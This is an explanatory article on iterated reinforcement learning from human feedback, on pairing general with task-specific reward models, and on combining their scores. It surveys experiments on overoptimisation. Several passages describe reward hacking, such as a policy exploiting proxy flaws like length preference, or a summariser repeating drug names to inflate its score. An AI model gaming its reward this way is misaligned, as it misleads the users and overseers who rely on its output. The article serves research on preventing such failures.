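# Combining general and task-specific reward models in iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback

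## What are iterated RLHF and reward overoptimisation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits aims that people can recognise more easily than they can define. For example, most readers can pick the better of two explanations, though few could state a rule for what makes an explanation good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the *policy*, so that its responses get high scores from the reward model.

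RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Today it is one part of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers use RLHF for qualities that have no answer key, such as tone, tact or the usefulness of a summary.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore repeat the whole cycle of training the reward model and the policy with new feedback, which is called *iterated* RLHF. Another possible safeguard is to use two reward models, one trained on broad preference data and one on data from the specific task.

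### From preference pairs to a reward

RLHF learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The label does not record whether the user preferred it for the correct name, the caution or the length, and only comparison with many other pairs can separate these reasons.

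The usual route from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let x be the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the other one, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training the reward model means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average over all pairs of

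−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A pair adds 0.31 to this sum when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so pairs ranked in the wrong order change the model most. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

The formula depends only on differences between scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. This is harmless with one reward model but matters with two, because a score of 3 from one need not mean the same as a score of 3 from the other.

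The formula also makes the strong assumption that all annotators share a single scale of quality, give or take some noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but some arises because people want different things.

### The objective, and two ways of pursuing it

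With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is an average over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The reference policy π_ref is normally the instruction-following model that training started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises differences from the reference policy.

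The exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). The exponential can turn small reward errors into large errors in the policy, which explains much of reward overoptimisation. If the reward model overrates one response by one point, that response becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to other responses, when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

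Developers cannot compute this solution directly for a language model, so they approximate it, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It limits the size of each update so that one batch of scores cannot change the policy abruptly.

*Best-of-n sampling* needs no training at all: draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers like it because the distance it covers has a simple formula,

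KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Strictly, the formula is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved the equality with a model that has two equally likely outputs. Its true KL never passes log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows for ever. They also showed that the formula is close when each single response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long free-text answers usually meet that condition, but one-word answers may not.

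### One round, and then the loop

In a single round, the starting policy generates two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and people mark the better of each pair. Developers train a reward model on these choices and then train the policy against it.

By the end of the round the policy has changed, but the reward model has been trained only on the old policy's responses. If the longer responses were usually better, the reward model may have learned that length is good. The new policy then writes responses longer than any in the training data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalisation gap, which is the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs.

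Iterated RLHF closes the gap by collecting new human labels in each round. In the notation of *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), round t starts with a dataset D_t of preference pairs. Developers fit a reward model r_t to D_t and train a policy π_t against r_t. They then sample new pairs of responses from π_t, have people label them, and add them to D_t to make D_(t+1). The next reward model therefore learns from responses like those the latest policy writes.

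The usual source for iterated RLHF is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They had found that their reward models became unreliable at high scores. In one test, they trained two reward models, each on half of their comparisons, then trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. They note that the test is not conclusive, since two reward models trained on the same pool of data can make the same errors. They attributed the problem to a shortage of comparisons among very good responses. To address it, they had crowdworkers talk to the newest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained the reward model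 and the policy roughly once a week.

The improvement might simply have come from having more data, so they ran a controlled experiment. One policy was trained with about 44,000 comparisons from the early models. The other used the same number, split equally between the early models, best-of-n sampling against early reward models, and the iterated policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This suggests that each label on later policies' responses was more useful than one on early models' responses. The evidence covers only one kind of data (helpfulness in conversation) and one reward model at a time, so it supports the loop but doesn't show that pairing reward models helps.

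The same experiments suggest that iterated RLHF has limits. The final reward model predicted preferences with 74% accuracy on responses from the early models, 70% on those from best-of-n sampling, and 67% on those from the iterated policies. Good responses are harder to rank than mediocre ones, so the reward model's task gets harder each round. RLHF also tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which narrows the next round's data. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by deploying several snapshots of the policy to crowdworkers at once.

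Later theory supports the basic reasoning. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound for RLHF with a separate term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's outputs. Collecting preferences on outputs closer to the policy's can shrink that term, but the analysis does not provide a rule for how many preferences to collect.

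### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* is training that keeps raising the learned score, called the *proxy reward*, while the result stalls or gets worse by the standard that matters, called the *gold reward*. *Reward hacking* is when the policy exploits a specific flaw in the proxy reward, such as a tendency to score long answers too highly. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

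Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score throughout. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model's larger size matters because it mimics how human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture fully.

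The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Simple curves described the gold score well. With d = √KL, the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, they are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward. The coefficients α and β depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy's size and data, and this β has nothing to do with the KL price above. Roughly, α is the initial rate of gain and β is the rate at which the gain spoils. Setting the slope of the first curve to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The second curve bends more gently and cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

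The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so overoptimisation set in more slowly. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy performed better at the start but peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

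Gao and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty, a standard part of RLHF, only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Still, Bai and colleagues had already set their penalty coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

The gold reward curve turns down only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy's outputs become less like those the proxy was trained on. One such error is a preference for length that continues past the point where length helps. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would only make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy predicts, because selecting on the proxy partly selects for high noise. Gao and colleagues tie this noise to α and the growing errors mostly to β.

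That split leads to a prediction about iterated RLHF. Suppose that developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Iterating for k rounds adds β · d · log k, which is 1.4βd for four rounds and 2.1βd for eight. The gain comes only from the β term, so new reward models correct extrapolation errors but do not reduce ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues derived this formula without running iterated RLHF, and they expected it to fail for large k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later reported experiments over several rounds.

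The curves were fitted to one family of models. The experiments also use a gold model in place of a person, so experiments of this design cannot detect when labellers choose responses that merely look right. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) has since replaced the square-root rule with an exact limit on the reward available at a given KL.

The role of data has become clearer too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as picking the best of many items, whose true values follow a bell curve, with only comparisons to go on. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

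s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of gold rewards, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that a given prompt makes relevant. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation has no information left to work with. Since the logarithm grows so slowly, doubling the useful budget takes roughly the square of the number of comparisons.

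They tested how peak gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained only 80%. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact form. The theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, which is not the case in the iterated loop.

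### Three things that drift

The word *drift* has three meanings in this field, and they call for different remedies.

*Policy drift* is the policy's movement away from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Some drift is necessary because the policy can't improve without changing. The KL penalty and early stopping both limit it.

*Drift of the reward model's accuracy* is the change in how well its scores match the gold standard on the responses that the policy now writes. It can occur even if the reward model stays the same, because the responses it scores have changed. A good score on a fixed benchmark does not rule out this drift, so *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to watch for responses with unusually high reward but weak independent support, and to test policies with something other than the reward model that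 trained them.

A policy can drift during training without the reward becoming less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and checks it against an answer key on all 25,600 samples of each training run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. This is encouraging for questions with right answers, but the same check can't be run on tasks such as summarising, which have no answer key.

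*Drift of preferences* is a change in the standard by which responses are judged. It happens when users come to want something else or when the labelling process changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that alter human judgements. A company that rewrites its labelling guidelines between rounds can get the opposite label for the same pair even though nobody's tastes have changed. Some of the old comparisons are then wrong, so reusing them is risky. If only the reward model's accuracy has drifted, the old comparisons are still correct but incomplete, and it is sensible to pool them with new ones.

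### Why pair a general reward model with a task-specific one?

A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' visits might ask its doctors to compare pairs of summaries, then train a reward model on a few thousand of their choices. This would be a *task-specific reward model*, trained on preferences or ratings collected for one narrow job. The hospital could also download a *general reward model*, trained on broad and usually open preference data that cover many kinds of prompt, from recipes to computer code.

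Each reward model has a weakness. The general model was trained on few visit summaries, if any, and may give a high score to a warm, fluent paragraph that leaves out a changed dose. The task-specific model has learned what doctors look for, but only from readable summaries written by one early policy. If the doctors tended to choose the summary that mentioned more of the medication, a policy trained against this score can drift towards an unreadable string of repeated drug names. The doctors never saw text like this, so their data contain no examples of it being rejected. The general model's data very likely do include people rejecting repetitive, garbled text.

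The two models are paired in the hope that the task-specific model will supply knowledge of the job, while the general model will give low scores to outputs that the task-specific model scores highly but that are bad in ordinary ways. In terms of the gold-model experiments, the general model would keep the β term small, where the task-specific model has to extrapolate.

The bound from Aouad and colleagues gives a loose reason to think that the two datasets complement each other. It depends on the product pM, the number of comparisons that bear on the prompt. Nearly all of a few thousand comparisons of visit summaries bear on the next visit summary. Only a small fraction of a million general comparisons may do so, but those cover faults that the doctors' data lack. The theorem is about a single pool of comparisons, so applying it to two datasets is only an analogy.

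Combining the two models helps only if they make different mistakes. If the doctors and the general public both tended to choose longer answers, both reward models will overrate length, and adding the second score won't correct the error. The hospital can ask its doctors for new comparisons every round, but it will probably leave the downloaded general model unchanged. As the policy moves further from that model's training data each round, the general model, which was meant to be the safeguard, can become less accurate.

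## Should general and task-specific data train one reward model or two?

The hospital with its doctors' comparisons and a downloaded general reward model could instead build a single reward model from both general and task-specific data, which would take less compute to run than two. Whether it should depends on what each kind of data leaves out and how much of each a single model can learn.

Most experiments on this question report *pair accuracy*, the share of held-out preference pairs in which a reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. High pair accuracy does not guarantee that training against the reward model will produce a good policy. Some experiments also use the reward model to pick the best of several responses, and those on a method called UMM-RM train policies with PPO. All the results below come from a single round of training, so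 they are indirect evidence about iterated RLHF.

### What each kind of data leaves out

General preference data can be narrower than the name suggests. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, took three public datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on one dataset at a time and tested them on every dataset in the same group, with no training examples from the others. They call this change of dataset *preference-domain shift*. Their main interest was in reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but for comparison they also trained some on the datasets' own labels. With Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, those models had the following pair accuracies for helpfulness:

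| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61% on Anthropic Helpful, while the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored 73%, so the first had about half the second's advantage over guessing. Across the two families of language models in the study, training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. Some models trained on a different dataset scored higher than the model trained on the target dataset. For example, a model trained on the safety dataset RAIL scored 96% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored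 89%.

The datasets differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which differences caused the results. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labelled both datasets, whereas GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. All six datasets are open, so the study does not test moving from general data to a narrow task. It does suggest that the variety of a downloaded reward model's training data limits how general the model is.

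The loss also affects the choice of responses. This time, Le and colleagues used reward models trained on a weaker model's labels and had them pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. With ordinary training, the model trained on UltraFeedback picked the right response 54% of the time, compared with about 45% for those trained on the other two datasets and 25% for random guessing.

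The most direct evidence of what general reward models miss in professional work comes from law. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs, 784 of which concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the professional questions and their good answers. A language model then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The flaws include invented authority, a missing reasoning step, and the removal of necessary caveats. Because the two answers are almost equally long, a reward model cannot use length to identify the better one.

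Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 of the pairs. Overall accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%, but it was far lower in some categories. On answers stripped of their caveats, the best model reached 77% and the worst 21%, meaning the worst gave the higher score to the overconfident answer in nearly four out of five cases. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, was less accurate overall than one with 3 billion.

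When the categories are weighted by size, five of the eight models did better on the professional pairs than on the benchmark's 419 general pairs, which come from the hard part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. RM-Mistral, for example, scored 81% on the professional pairs and 58% on the general ones. The results therefore do not show that general reward models are consistently worse at professional material. A hospital or law firm should instead expect a general reward model to do poorly in particular areas, which cannot be identified from its overall accuracy.

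### Training one model on both kinds of data

The simplest way to use both sources is to pool them. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues further trained each of the eight reward models on about 160 of their professional pairs mixed with three or five times as many general pairs. With the five-to-one mixture, average accuracy on each model's weakest professional categories rose from 62% to 70%. Accuracy on the other categories also rose slightly.

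The paper's own method, HARVE, reached 86% on the weak categories without any training. These reward models compute a score as w · h, where h is the list of numbers in the model's final layer and w is a fixed list of weights. For each type of flaw, HARVE takes pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher and averages the difference in h between the flawed and the good answer, which gives a direction for that flaw. It then subtracts from w the part that lies along those directions, so that the flaws no longer earn reward.

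This edit adds task knowledge to a general model with few resources, but three of the eight models lost up to two points on the categories it did not target. It also requires examples of each flaw in advance. The researchers measured pair accuracy and did not train a policy. Training one might have exposed flaws that nobody had listed.

A second approach is to train on general data first and then on task data. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, using LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and four domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Collecting human preferences for each domain would have been expensive, so they simulated them. They had ChatGPT answer each of 13,000 instructions as a researcher, a manager, a talk-show host and a poet, and they also kept the instruction's original answer. In each domain, they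 counted the matching persona's answer as better than the other four, which gave 52,000 comparisons per domain.

Labels of this kind mostly reflect a way of speaking. For example, one instruction was to write a ten-word sentence beginning with "I love". The researcher wrote about exploring new places with friends, and the manager wrote about spending time with family and friends. An academic has no obvious reason to prefer the first. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model can learn a new preference without losing the old ones, but it provides little evidence about professional expertise.

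Training on about 91,000 general comparisons before the domain data raised average accuracy on held-out domain pairs from 77.9% to 83.1%. Models trained only on the domain data stayed close to guessing on general preferences, at about 54% for helpfulness and 49% for harmlessness, so task data of this kind cannot replace general data.

Domain training then reduced general accuracy. The table shows accuracy on general test pairs before and after domain training, averaged over the four domains. In the middle column, general training used only Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the last column, it also used the WebGPT dataset, which compares answers to questions, and the GPT-4-LLM dataset, in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models.

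| General test set | Anthropic data only | With WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM added |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 73.0% → 71.3% | 73.1% → 71.6% |
| Harmless | 72.5% → 72.6% | 72.6% → 73.2% |
| WebGPT | 64.0% → 60.7% | 71.3% → 68.0% |
| GPT-4-LLM | 90.8% → 85.4% | 96.8% → 96.5% |

Broader general data nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy on GPT-4-LLM but left the drop on WebGPT unchanged. It also lowered accuracy on the domain pairs by about one point. Cheng and colleagues also credit an extra loss term that trains the reward model to reproduce the preferred responses, but at the strength they recommend, it changed average accuracy by less than a point on every general test set.

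Accuracy can fall much further when the task data conflict with the general data. The researchers also trained a reward model to prefer the original answers, written by an older OpenAI model, over those of the four personas. Its accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell from 91% to 33%, far below chance, while its accuracy on harmlessness hardly changed. It probably learned to reward the older model's plainer style, which GPT-4 tends to score lower. With the broader general data, accuracy fell less, from 97% to 79%. Learning from general data thus offers some protection, but later training can reverse what the model learned.

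If general training supplies most of what a reward model needs, a small amount of task data may be enough. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GRAM* with a *generative* reward model, which reads two responses and writes "A" or "B" to indicate the better one. They first trained it to write pairs of responses to prompts, which requires no preference labels, and then to predict preferences in general data. With 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, the resulting model reached 75.6% accuracy on summarisation, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 comparisons.

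The figure of 3,000 understates how much of the task the model had seen, because its general data already included summaries. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the unlabelled data, then trained every version on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% with no unlabelled data, 67.4% with general data without summaries, 71.6% with general data that included summaries, and 74.7% with summaries alone. Unlabelled pairs may therefore help an organisation with few expert labels. The hospital, for example, can generate any number of visit summaries without asking a doctor to compare them.

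Wang and colleagues also used their general model, GRAM, for best-of-n sampling with up to 244 responses, before training it on any specific task. A separate reward model, trained on other preference data, provided the gold-standard scores. With ordinary reward models, these scores began to fall beyond a KL divergence of about 3 nats, or roughly n = 54. GRAM largely avoided this decline. The test gives some evidence about overoptimisation of a general reward model, but none about what happens after task training.

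### Averaging the weights of two models

Two models can also be combined after training by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This can work when both models started from the same pretrained network and their weights have changed only slightly since. For small changes in the weights, a model's output changes roughly in proportion, so averaging the weights roughly averages the outputs. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a model with meaningless outputs.

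Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, used this to add knowledge of mathematics and programming to a general reward model. They merged it with a language model that had been fine-tuned on the domain:

θ_merged = λ · θ_domain + (1 − λ) · θ_reward.

θ stands for a model's weights, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share that comes from the domain model. The final layer, which produces the score, comes from the reward model alone. The main experiments used λ = 0.35. Accuracy fell when λ was large, and the researchers recommend choosing a value between 0.2 and 0.5 using a small set of preference pairs from the domain.

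The general reward model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained on UltraFeedback. It scored 68.2% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Merging it with a mathematical model raised that score to 79.6% or 85.2%, depending on the mathematical model used. Merging it with a programming model raised accuracy on code from 78.9% to 84.3%. Accuracy fell slightly in other areas, by two to three points on difficult chat and about one point on safety.

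Lin and colleagues also used the merged models to choose the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, which have an answer key. The share of correct choices rose from 35.3% to about 40.6%. On programming problems it stayed at 17.2%, perhaps because few of the 16 attempts were correct. The team did not train a policy or try domains such as medicine and law.

DogeRM combines a general reward model with a domain language model instead of a task-specific reward model, so the only domain preferences it needs are the few pairs used to choose λ. But the domain model supplies only knowledge. A medical language model might help a reward model recognise a wrong dose, but it gives no information about which details a hospital's doctors want in a visit summary.

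Averaging weights can also combine several reward models. The *weight-averaged reward models* (WARM) method trains several models from the same starting network with different settings, such as the learning rate, then averages their weights into one reward model. The result approximates an ensemble but requires running only one model. Like any combination of reward models, it keeps the errors that all the members share.

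Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one model. They copy parts of a fine-tuned language model into eight *experts*, which begin as identical blocks of weights and become different during training. One expert processes every token. A small network called a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on preference data, a weighted average turns the eight experts back into one block:

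θ_merged = α · θ_shared + the weighted sum of the other experts' θ.

The shared expert keeps a fixed weight α, normally 0.75. The other experts' weights add up to 1 − α, and the method learns them from 1,000 preference pairs. The shared expert is meant to learn preferences that hold for all prompts, and the others more specific ones. But both kinds of expert learn from a single preference dataset, so UMM-RM only resembles a merger of general and task-specific reward models.

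Its experiments matter here because Fu and Xue used the reward models to train policies. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps with reward models based on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward. With an ordinary reward model, gold reward rose early and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. With UMM-RM, gold reward peaked higher and declined less. When UMM-RM's router used four or six experts, gold reward was also generally higher than with WARM or ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

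The shared expert's weight, α, made a large difference. At α = 0.1, proxy reward rose late in training while gold reward fell. Gold reward peaked highest at 0.75 but then declined, and it ended highest at 0.5. Merging did not always help. With six experts, the merged model's gold reward peaked higher but later fell, while the unmerged model's mostly kept rising. The gold model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so the comparison could miss errors that both learned from that data.

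### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

Training on a mixture of domains can fail because the domains pull the weights in different directions. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, explain this with the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. Suppose that training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on domains a and b, with gradients g_a and g_b. A step of size η then changes the loss on domain a by about

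−η · (λ_a · |g_a|² + λ_b · g_a · g_b),

where λ_a and λ_b are the weights of the two domains. The first term always helps domain a. The second helps when the two gradients point in similar directions, but when they point in opposite directions, g_a · g_b is negative and learning domain b undoes progress on a. The same reasoning applies to a mixture of general and task-specific preferences.

Su and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, using about 74,000 preference pairs from mathematics, code and safety. Their baseline was one model trained on all three domains with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. When they added safety data to a mixture of mathematics and code, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 84.7% to 81.8%.

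Their method, RM-OPD, first trains a separate specialist for each domain. It then *distils* them by training a single student model to imitate all three. The student writes its own judgement of a pair, and the specialist for that domain computes the probability of each token. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the specialist assigns it a lower one. The student thus gets feedback on every step of its reasoning, whereas the baseline gets feedback only on whether the final verdict was correct. With RM-OPD, adding safety lowered performance in mathematics by only one point.

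The table gives average pair accuracy over 16 test sets for the two language models that Su and colleagues started from. Each separate specialist scored the test sets in its own domain.

| Starting model | Mixed-domain training | RM-OPD | Separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.5% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.7% | 76.1% | 75.1% |

Distillation beat mixed training in both cases. It was two points less accurate than separate specialists with Qwen and one point more accurate with DeepSeek, so combining the models does not always reduce accuracy.

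In the experiments, mixing sources also let mathematics dominate training unless the researchers corrected for the length of its judgements. Those judgements made up 63% of the tokens the student wrote, against 22% for code and 15% for safety. Without the correction, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. A hospital that mixed a few thousand task-specific comparisons with a million general ones would face a more extreme imbalance and would need to decide how much weight to give each source.

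On ordinary chat, which none of the specialists had trained on, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, mixed training 58.1% and the untrained starting model 59.4%. Combining the three specialists did not produce a general reward model, so broad coverage would probably require general data as a further source. These results are all pair accuracies, and Su and colleagues did not test whether their model gives a policy a better reward to train on.

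### What a single reward model gives up

Using two reward models of the same size instead of one doubles the memory and the compute needed to score each response. Two models also need a rule for combining their scores into one reward, whereas a single model learns the balance between general and task-specific data during training or takes it from a setting such as λ.

The main argument for keeping two models is that disagreement between them can reveal a mistake in either one. Suppose that the hospital's task-specific model gives a summary 4 points and its general model gives it 0, on scales that the hospital has made comparable. The summary may be useful but written in an unusual style, or the policy may have learned to repeat drug names to raise its score. Either way, the gap is a reason to show the summary to a doctor. A merged model that behaved like the average of the two would give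 the summary 2 points, the same as a summary that both models scored 2, so the hospital would not see the disagreement.

A separate general model is also unaffected when task training goes wrong. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell to 33%, an unchanged copy of the general model would still have scored 91% on the same pairs. Growing disagreement between the two models would have been a warning. With only the retrained model, the developers would have had to use a general test set to notice the fall.

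None of these experiments tests this argument by comparing the two designs directly. A fair test would train both designs on the same general and task-specific data, train a policy against each, and judge the policies by a standard independent of both. Fu and Xue's comparison comes closest, and it favours a single model. UMM-RM generally gave higher gold reward than ensembles of four models, including one that used the lowest of the four scores. But the models in each ensemble had all been trained on the same preferences, so one model's score was unlikely to correct another's error. A model trained on doctors' choices and one trained on the public's would be more likely to give different scores when one of them is wrong.

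Two models offer this protection only if someone uses their disagreement, either in the reward or as a signal to collect more labels. A hospital that averaged the two scores would have to train and run both models for roughly the same result as a merged one. It could still look at the separate scores later, which could be valuable in iterated RLHF because each round brings new task-specific comparisons, and a single model that learns from them alone could lose a little general accuracy every time. Mixing general pairs into each retraining is a plausible remedy, and the pooled training by Liu and colleagues supports this somewhat, though only for one small update.

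## How are the scores of several reward models combined?

Training needs a single reward for each response, so a developer with two reward models needs a rule for combining their scores. Most of the rules below come from ensembles, which are sets of reward models trained on the same preference data, or from systems that balance several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the experiments behind these rules pairs a general reward model with a task-specific one over repeated rounds, so they are indirect evidence for iterated RLHF.

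### Putting scores on one scale

Bradley-Terry training does not determine the absolute level of a reward model's scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of ensembles, points out that this level can even vary between prompts, by any constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt.

This constant doesn't change how an average ranks the responses to a prompt, because it shifts the average by the same amount for every response. But it can change how a minimum ranks them. Suppose the general model gives two summaries scores of 1 and 0, while the task-specific model gives them 0 and 2. The lower score is 0 for both summaries, so they tie. Adding 10 to both task-specific scores changes none of that model's predictions, but the general score is now the lower one for both summaries, so the first summary wins. Subtracting 10 instead makes the task-specific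 score the lower one, so the second summary wins. The arbitrary constant therefore determines which model ranks the summaries. Medians of three or more models have the same problem, as do penalties for disagreement, because a constant gap between two models counts as disagreement on every response.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a small term to the loss for each pair:

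−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²,

where η is a small positive number. The new term is zero when the two scores add up to zero. Adding 10 to both would leave the first term unchanged but raise the second, so training settles on one value of C(x). The gap between the scores remains free, since 3 and −3 add up to zero just as 1 and −1 do. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as a doctor's verdict that a summary is safe to file, have no such constant and need no correction.

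The extra term suits an ensemble because all its members are trained on the same pairs. With a general and a task-specific model, a score of zero would mean roughly "average among public chatbot answers" from the general model and "average among early visit summaries" from the task-specific one. *Standardising* the scores within each prompt makes them comparable. This involves computing the mean m and standard deviation s of each model's scores for several responses to the prompt, then replacing each score r with (r − m)/s. A standardised score of 1 then means one standard deviation above that model's average for those responses.

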